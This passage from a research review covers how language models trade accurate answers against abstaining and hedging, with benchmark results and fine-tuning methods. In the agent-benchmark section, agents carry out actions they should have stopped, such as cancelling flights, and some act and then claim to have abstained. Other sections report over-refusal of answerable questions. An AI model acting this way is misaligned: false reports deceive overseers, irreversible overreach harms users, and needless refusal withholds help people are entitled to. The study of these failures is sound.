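One more attempt adds 1 to the number of questions attempted, *A*, and, with probability *p*, 1 to the number correct, *C*. On average, this raises the score if *p* is more than half the current F1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led at launch with 55.6%, so a model at that level gains by attempting any question it has more than a 28% chance of getting right. The simulated model would score 75% by answering everything and 51% by abstaining enough to reach the 5% target.

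Evasive responses are also hard to grade. Haas and colleagues had the grader assess each response ten times, then examined those with the most inconsistent grades. Hedges and soft refusals were a recurring cause. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. A model responded that it was a very long time but that the show didn't give a number. The answer key gives 7, so the response could count as a wrong answer or as a refusal.

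Yona and colleagues plotted the results of SimpleQA Verified and found that most leading models of 2025 declined few questions and made many errors. The models with fewer errors achieved this by declining many questions, and no model had high accuracy both on all questions and on the ones it attempted.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on the benchmark has since risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. But recent scores don't all measure the same behaviour. The research institute Epoch AI runs the test itself and reports the plain share of correct answers. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions without further instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

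In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and it retired the scores measured without this instruction. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The scores now measure how much a model can recall when told to guess, so they no longer measure how models trade accuracy against declining to answer.

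*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises errors directly. It uses 6,000 expert-level questions, generated by an automated system, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are prompted to answer only if confident. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a refusal or partly correct answer 0. This scoring corresponds to *L* = 1 and an answering threshold of 0.5. The net score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, from −100 to 100.

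At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores on the benchmark's own pages have since risen a great deal. The March and August 2026 figures below are from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, and the newest are from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting the net score from the share of correct answers gives the share of wrong answers.

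| Model | Date of scores | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all responses that weren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 5 | 31% | about 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 16 | 40% | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22% | about 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 43 | 22% | about 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 60% |

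The last row uses harder questions because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score at launch, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest now. The leading model's wrong answers have fallen from 31% of questions to 12%, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. This fits the view of Yona and colleagues that most progress on factual questions has come from training more facts into models, and little from making models better at detecting which facts they lack.

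Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro and lost only one point of accuracy. With the simulation's distributions, preventing that share of errors would have meant losing about a sixth of the correct answers, or nine points. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro separated its correct answers from its wrong ones better than the simulation assumed, or it could have answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but declined some of them. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

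The last column of the table is the benchmark's "hallucination rate". The lowest is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so Gemini 4 Carbon can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. It could still be the better choice where errors do more harm. At *L* = 3, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would earn 79 − 36 = 43 points per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon's would earn more if it got just over half the questions right.

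A low hallucination rate does not measure how much a model knows, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the company's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoidance of hallucination at 5%.

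### Questions that a model cannot answer

Every question in both of these benchmarks has an answer that a model might know. Other tests contain questions for which abstaining is the right response, so a model that recognises them loses nothing by declining to answer. AbstentionBench (2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions in six scenarios, including questions that depend on information newer than the model and maths problems that lack a necessary fact. Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining, and further training in step-by-step reasoning made models abstain less. Yona and colleagues suggest that such training rewards models for completing a line of reasoning, even when they should stop.

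A newer test found a similar effect of reasoning, though the result depends on what counts as abstaining. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses 1,000 questions based on the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. The March 2025 version of the wiki could answer 700 of them, and the other 300 were about features it didn't cover until later. One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, responding that the text it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working from memory, made up a value of 8 (the real one is 4).

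Qwen3 32B gave a third kind of response, stating that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because old documents can't rule out a new item.

They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some with reasoning both on and off. When the models worked from memory, they correctly abstained on an average of 17% of the unanswerable questions. With five passages retrieved from the older wiki, that figure rose to 56%, and the models also attempted 97% of the answerable questions, up from 91%. Better evidence improved both, so the trade-off between answering and abstaining isn't fixed.

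Letting models request up to two more rounds of retrieval undid part of the gain. Correct abstentions fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a page about Magma Cubes and treated the two as the same.

Thirteen models could run with reasoning on or off. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on significantly lowered correct abstentions in eight models and raised them in none. The average drop across all thirteen was 14 percentage points. This finding changes under a more lenient rule that counts premise denials as abstentions. More than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, so part of the effect comes from a change in how models decline. With retrieval, reasoning had almost no effect on average, because it helped the Qwen3 models by about 12 points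 and hurt the others by about as much.

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that other researchers had tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B gave 89.3% correct abstentions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%. The base model had scored 43% on the questions that Trust-Align declined, not much below its overall 49%, so the tuning did little to target questions the model would have got wrong.

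Abstain-R1 3B had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. Part of that abstention rate came from its special prompt, which raised the untuned model's rate to 75.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had not tuned this way, matched the 87.7% rate and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. All three tuned models mostly moved along the trade-off between correct abstentions and attempted answers already seen among other models.

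DeclineCraft accepts answers from memory as well as from retrieved documents, which put Trust-Align at a disadvantage because it is trained to answer only from the documents. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, did much better on the two measures combined, correctly abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones.

### Agents that should not act

An AI agent can do more harm than a chatbot by going ahead when it should stop, because it uses tools to book, delete or send things. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the first task is fine to carry out, and the second has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. An agent scores only if it does the first task and either declines the second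 or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 90.5% of the tasks to carry out and 65.4% of the tasks to decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better on the tasks to decline than on those to carry out.

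An agent should need more confidence before it changes something than before it writes a report, because its mistakes may be irreversible. In the formula, *L* is larger, which raises the threshold. Liu and colleagues found no sign that models make this adjustment. On tasks that called for restraint, models declined in words 63% of the time when the task involved changing something and 62% when it only asked for information.

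In about 20% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it went ahead without objection. In another 18%, it took no harmful action but didn't explain that it was declining, so the user might not know that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have abstained. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it from a tool.

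### Answering with a hedge instead

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer questions it is unsure about, but hedge those answers. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, the model declined 59 of every 100 questions to reach the 5% target, though it would have answered 39 of them correctly. If it hedges those answers instead, the user gets 41 plain answers, 88% of them correct, and 59 hedged answers, 66% of them correct. The user loses no correct answers and can see which ones are more likely to be wrong.

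All 25 errors remain, 20 of them hedged and 5 stated plainly. A user who has time to check the hedged answers is much better off than if the chatbot had refused to give them, but one who overlooks the hedges is exposed to every error.

Yona and colleagues argue that models could learn to hedge faithfully because the wording only has to match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. That likelihood depends on the model rather than the world, whereas withholding only wrong answers requires a signal that separates truth from error. If a model would give the same wrong answer every time, a faithful response contains no hedge. Yona and colleagues call this an "honest mistake" that only better knowledge can fix.

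A model that hedges well has been compared to a doctor whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. The comparison is a little generous. A doctor's confidence is useful to a patient because it is related to being right. For models, that relation is limited by how well they can tell their correct answers from their wrong ones, which is also why abstaining loses correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers but doesn't make the model any better at telling which ones are correct.

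Hedging is also a poor substitute for restraint once a system can act. The message "I've cancelled your flight, though I'm not sure you wanted me to" doesn't help the passenger. Yona and colleagues suggest that agents search for information, check a conflicting source or stop when their confidence is low.

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers because constant hedging slows them down and can look like incompetence, especially in writing or coding. They reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative work, and that in a long response a hedge can apply to a single date or line of code. This answers the complaint that hedges would appear everywhere, but it doesn't show that people asking factual questions would choose a chatbot that hedges over one that sounds sure. They acknowledge that user expectations would have to change too.

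A more technical objection is that better probes might separate true answers from errors. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity, here to predict whether an answer is true. If models do represent truth internally, researchers should keep looking for that representation, and finding it could let models abstain while withholding fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues agree that the search is worthwhile but doubt that a single representation of truth covers the whole range of obscure facts. Existing probes often fail on new kinds of question, and models make some errors with high internal confidence. Training models to "confess" has worked for deliberate rule-breaking but not for hallucinations.

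That evidence shows the limits of current methods but doesn't prove that those limits are permanent, which is why they present their claim as a conjecture. Hedging would be useful even if the conjecture were false. If a probe raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95, a model could decline its doubtful questions while losing few correct answers, but it could also use the probe to hedge the answers most likely to be wrong.

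## Why chatbots sound sure by default

Chatbots express little doubt unless a prompt asks for it. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several of them excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT got 67% of its answers wrong, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues recount in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

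Pretraining helps explain why models make false statements at all. Most of the certainty in their wording seems to come from later training.

### False statements from pretraining

Some false statements copy errors in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make others even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof compares generating statements with the task of classifying them as valid or invalid. In the classification test, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

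error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. If the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E* make up 70% of what it generates but only 60% of the training text, *δ* is 0.1. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. In this example, scaling down the probabilities of all those statements by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining should make an adjustment that simple.

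Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. True dates make up half the test, so the classifier gets half the statements wrong. No date's probability exceeds the cutoff, so *δ* is 0, and the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

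For facts with no pattern behind them, the minimum error rate depends on the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays are the only mention of that person's birthday, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The errors needn't be about the people mentioned once. Single mentions indicate how much is missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 fish in a net are each the only one of their species in the net, the next fish has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Likewise, about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

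The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the share of single mentions, *s*:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* = 0.2, *δ* = 0 and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. With one million examples, it is only about 8%.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is random and independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Relaxing the first two assumptions wouldn't necessarily reduce the model's errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to increase them. They also cite follow-up experiments that largely support the predicted relation between single mentions and false statements. Other errors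 have different causes. For example, counting the letters in a word follows a simple rule, but models are bad at it because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

The pretrained model gives a date for a birthday it hasn't seen, rather than "I don't know", because it imitates its training text, and someone who writes an obituary usually knows the date. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the data wouldn't remove the problem, since the bound already accounts for them.

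The result doesn't imply that a model must make errors if developers later train it to abstain. If a model always responds "I don't know" where the training text gives a date, it makes no errors, *δ* is 1, and the bound falls below zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presented an earlier version of the theorem that left out prompts and abstention. In that title, "calibrated" means matching the training text. A chatbot could abstain on every unfamiliar birthday and still state accurate percentages for the answers it gives.

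The theorem also does not explain why false statements sound sure. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) examined a popular pretraining dataset and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. A model that imitated those answers would hedge fairly often.

Early pretrained models leaned toward hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared hedges with "strengtheners", phrases such as "I'm sure" that add certainty. Hedges outnumbered strengtheners in the original GPT-3 and in a version fine-tuned on example responses. In a later version trained on human preferences, strengtheners outnumbered hedges. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chat versions. In these models, which date from 2020 to 2023, the change came after pretraining.

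### The wording of example responses

Fine-tuning on example responses could encourage confident wording if the examples rarely hedge. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty and uncertainty in 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets used for instruction tuning. Markers of certainty outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous.

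This is weak evidence. The balance between two kinds of marker doesn't measure what share of responses contain a hedge. The list of strengtheners also includes "should", "will" and "evidence", which often have nothing to do with confidence, so a recipe with the sentence "you should preheat the oven" would add to the count. The list even includes "likely" and "I believe", which many readers would take as hedges.

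An experiment with conversational roles gives better evidence that models imitate the wording around them. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial chatbots and told them to express their confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all. In a neutral setting, most models used no expression of confidence or only one kind. When prompted to play a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often with both words and numbers. The questions were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the extra doubt.

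In some combinations of model and role, strengtheners were associated with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones, but in others the relation was reversed. Ulmer and colleagues propose "anthropomimetic uncertainty", meaning that chatbots should communicate doubt the way people do. They want a model to use the same expression for similar levels of confidence, explain its reasons for doubt and adapt to the user. Imitation alone wouldn't achieve this, because people also hedge more when they speak to a monarch.

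### Raters and reward models

After fine-tuning a chatbot, developers often train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would choose. Its predictions then serve as the chatbot's rewards in reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the chatbot learns to avoid hedging.

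*Relying on the Unreliable* found a strong bias against hedging in an open reward model. The researchers asked for the capital of a country and scored opening phrases such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, ones that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the preference data used to train the model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. This means about 47% of the texts with hedges were the chosen ones, compared with the 50% expected without bias.

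That difference is small, and part of it may arise because writers hedge more when their answers are worse. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters seem to have preferred plain statements, which chatbots usually give.

Newer reward models have the same bias, even when the answers are identical apart from the hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark at the time. It compared "The answer is…" with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would score the plain version higher when the answer is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. All five scored the plain version higher even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

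Fein and colleagues then removed a single component, associated with hedging, from the reward models' internal activity. This reduced the bias against hedges in all five models, while their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The penalty on hedges therefore wasn't necessary for judging which response was better.

The study didn't train chatbots with these reward models, so it can't show how much of the bias a chatbot would inherit. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct, and attributes chatbots' overconfidence partly to that bias. Ulmer and colleagues cite the same kind of bias in a model trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The bias in reward models is well established, but how much it contributes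 to overconfidence in finished chatbots is less clear.

### What happens to intrinsic confidence

Later training also changes a model's confidence in its answers as well as its wording. Charts published by OpenAI in 2023 and reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. When pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence, a confidence of 0.6 meant roughly a 60% chance of being right.

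This explanation resembles the argument about *δ*. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a set of questions but that answer is right on only 60% of them, lowering the answer's probability would improve the model's predictions of the text. The model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach. Reasoning step by step makes that harder, and calibration was unreliable when pretrained models reasoned this way. It was also unreliable in chat versions, whatever the style of response, because reinforcement learning no longer rewards a model for predicting text.

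*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares chat models with the pretrained models they came from. It takes answers written by the chat models and measures the average word probability under both versions. Because the answers are the same, differences in accuracy can't explain the results. The table gives the calibration error on two sets of factual questions.

| Chat model | TriviaQA, own confidence | TriviaQA, pretrained model's confidence | Natural Questions, own confidence | Natural Questions, pretrained model's confidence |
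|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The pretrained models were much better calibrated, though far from perfect on the harder questions. Tan and colleagues compared published versions of Olmo 2 from several stages of its training and found that every later version was less well calibrated than the pretrained one.

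*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that chatbots sound sure by default because developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration. It also attributes the problem to the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

But later training doesn't have to make a model's confidence less reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same data in three ways. Fine-tuning on examples, including the model's own correct solutions and tasks that involved judging answers, reduced the calibration error to 0.034 and raised discrimination (AUROC) from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning left discrimination almost unchanged, at 0.809. It slightly reduced the calibration error, to 0.135, but only because the model became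 more accurate. Direct training on preferences gave similar results to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also change the point in a response at which a model's confidence helps predict whether it will succeed. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured how sharply its word probabilities favoured a few options. Before the model began its working, this measure distinguished problems it would solve from those it wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.59. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.32, which is below chance. The model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, so reversing the scores would give a more useful AUROC of 0.68.

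The same model's confidence was helpful once the working was complete. Li and colleagues took many attempts at each problem and chose the most common answer among the most confident 10%. This raised accuracy to 62.8%, from 57.4% when they used every attempt. The same method lowered accuracy for the versions trained in other ways. The two results don't conflict, because ranking attempts at one problem is a different task from ranking problems. Together they count against the simple claim that reinforcement learning destroys a model's confidence signal.

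A chatbot would sound surer if its confidence rose across all its answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even though its accuracy improved. A model with 0.98 confidence in nearly every answer would rarely hedge, even if its hedges matched its confidence perfectly.

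### Grading that rewards guessing

Rewards for correct answers also discourage abstention. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it can expect 64 correct answers and 36 errors, compared with 60 correct answers and no errors if it abstains. Guessing scores higher when grading counts only correct answers, 64 to 60, but abstaining does when each error loses a point, 60 to 28.

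Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, guessing beats abstaining whenever a model has any chance of being right. But this explains why models rarely abstain better than it explains why they rarely hedge. A grader that checks only the answer gives "I think it was 1961" the same mark as "1961", so hedging a guess doesn't lower a model's score. The lack of hedging is better explained by reward models' bias against it.

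Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to respond "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer.

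One of these problems describes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the problem gives the average of the rest. In the original, the numbers began with 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Abstention fell in all four models after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and only 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. With this mixture, the model abstained on 85% of the set, but it was less accurate on solvable problems, scoring 85% instead of 90% on school-level problems and 50% instead of 57% on a set from a harder competition. The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable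 problems and needed 30%.

This experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished chatbots, because changing the training problems and their rewards changed the behaviour. It is less clear what the retrained models learned. After retraining, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But the tests with answerable questions were mainly mathematics, so the model might also have abstained on factual questions that do have answers. Some of the training data was also flawed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% didn't meet the standard for an unanswerable question.

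AbstentionBench's finding that training in step-by-step reasoning reduces abstention points in the same direction.

Public benchmarks could have a similar influence without being part of training, if developers use benchmark scores to choose methods and models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge tests), SWE-bench (programming tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale for responses to real users. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair one that may contain false statements gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination. Some less prominent tests do reward abstention,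 including one in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer to questions that invite prejudice.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide a difference in reliability. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score without that instruction came from declining to answer.

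The incentive is real, but its influence on developers is untested. Nobody has compared chatbots from developers who chose models by accuracy with chatbots from otherwise similar developers who penalised errors. Developers also don't always follow the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test. Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to answer many questions on SimpleQA Verified, is another exception.

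## Fine-tuning on examples of hedging and declining

If later training makes chatbots sound too sure, a developer can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model on responses that contain hedges and refusals. But the right response depends on the model. If someone asks what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, "I don't know" is a good response from a model that never learned that he was a physicist, and a bad one from a model that did. The developer therefore has to build the examples around a particular model. Most methods follow the same recipe:

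1. Put many questions to the model, once or several times each.
2. Label each question by how often the answers are right or how often they agree with each other.
3. Write a response that fits the label, which may be a plain answer, a hedged answer or "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the pairs of questions and responses.

Suppose the model answers the DuBridge question ten times, with "physics" twice and "music" eight times. A developer with an answer key would see an accuracy of 0.2 and write "I don't know". A developer who only measured agreement would see a fairly confident model and might write "It was probably music", which is faithful to the model's intrinsic confidence but wrong.

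### Early versions

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk. BlenderBot got only 4.8% of trivia questions right. It worded 29% of its answers confidently, but 13.7% of those were correct.

They treated predicting errors and choosing words as separate problems. First, they trained a small predictor on 50,000 questions to estimate the chance that an answer was right, using the chatbot's internal activity. Then they fine-tuned the chatbot to respond to control tokens, which are markers in the input that set how confident the wording should be. If the predictor gave an answer less than a 37.5% chance of being right, the system reworded it to sound unsure. For example, the original chatbot described a garron as a type of lizard. The new system responded, "I'm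 not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard." (A garron is a small horse.)

Of the answers that still sounded confident, 38.9% were correct, nearly three times the original share. But the number of confident answers to the 3,793 test questions fell from 1,062 to 72, so the number that were both confident and correct fell from about 145 to 28.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. They gave it roughly 100 types of addition and subtraction problems, with 100 questions of each type, and labelled every answer with the model's accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 30 questions of one type right, all 100 answers were labelled 30%, including the correct ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. Applied to multiplication, the same method might give "10 × 10 = 100"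 a low confidence because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications.

The training transferred to some new material. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the calibration error was 16 percentage points, compared with 31 for a baseline that always gave the same confidence, chosen from the training data. But on multiplication and division, the error was 19 points, higher than the baseline's 9.

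When the labels were five words instead of percentages, names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". Fine-tuning can apparently tie a level of confidence to almost any word, whatever the word means to readers.

Ordinary hedges worked less well. After Zhou and colleagues taught GPT-3 to hedge when its word probabilities were low, 74% of its hedged answers were correct, compared with 83% of the others. When they taught it to add expressions of certainty instead, accuracy was 79% with or without them.

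### Learning to say "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trained three small open models to recognise questions they couldn't answer. The researchers asked each model every training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. One version kept the correct answer in every training response and added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right or "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong. The other version replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong with one of 16 refusals.

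Some of those refusals state that the answer is unknown, which the model's own ignorance doesn't justify. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a tuned model responded that the birthplace was not known, although the answer key gives Miami.

The table shows results for the version that learned to decline. The factual questions cover things like people's citizenship, and the exam questions are multiple choice.

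| Model and questions | Answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Correct after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, facts, familiar topics | 44% | 87% | 38% | 67% |
| LLaMA-13B, facts, new topics | 30% | 76% | 23% | 42% |
| LLaMA-13B, exams, familiar subjects | 43% | 57% | 24% | 43% |
| LLaMA-7B, exams, familiar subjects | 10% | 46% | 4% | 33% |

The tuned models were right more often when they answered, but they gave far fewer correct answers overall. This is partly because their training discarded many of the correct answers, while ordinary fine-tuning used all of them.

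What the models learned about when to decline transferred to new topics. On the factual questions in the second row, the original LLaMA-13B would have correctly answered 69% of the questions that the tuned model chose to answer, but only about 20% of those it declined. In the last row, the model over-refused severely, declining 90% of ordinary exam questions.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models tuned this way declined at least 97% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented creature, the Leogoteo. Because those sets contained no answerable questions, the results can't show whether the models also declined questions they should have answered.

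The rule for labelling training questions affects how often a model learns to decline. With one attempt per question, a question that the model gets right 40% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled as known. When Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran R-Tuning on newer models in *TIAR*, they had the model attempt each question 256 times and set the training answer to "I don't know" only if every attempt failed. Under this rule, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of being labelled as one it should answer, which makes sense only if wrong answers do almost no harm.

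Over-refusal can also spread beyond the questions in the training data. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts and less helpful with reasoning, coding or creative work. Over-refusal can be severe, as with Trust-Align, which declined more than half of the answerable questions in DeclineCraft.

The order of training matters too. Son and colleagues taught models to abstain and to give safety refusals in two stages. When safety refusals came first, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. When abstention came first, the models avoided these losses and still learned both kinds of refusal.

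### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

A model that hedges can still give answers it is unsure of. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) chose hedges from a fixed list according to the model's estimated chance of being right, and added them to its training answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which instead bases the hedges on how well the model's repeated answers to the same question agree, so it doesn't need an answer key.

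The method samples ten answers to each question and compares each one with the other nine. The share that don't contradict it is its confidence, which determines the hedge. Suppose that the answers to the question about Obama's birth give 1961 six times, 1962 twice, and 1960 and 1963 once each:

| Answer | Others that agree | Confidence | Training response | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | "It is likely that Barack Obama was born in 1961." | 6 |
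| 1962 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | "It is almost impossible that Barack Obama was born in 1962." | 2 |
| 1960 | 0 of 9 | 0 | "It is impossible that Barack Obama was born in 1960." | 1 |
| 1963 | 0 of 9 | 0 | "It is impossible that Barack Obama was born in 1963." | 1 |

All ten responses go into the training data. Since six of them still give 1961, the training should change the wording without changing how often the model gives each year. The full scale has nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", chosen to match how people interpret such words. A second model works the phrase into the sentence. A version that takes less compute adds "It is likely" or a similar sentence at the end.

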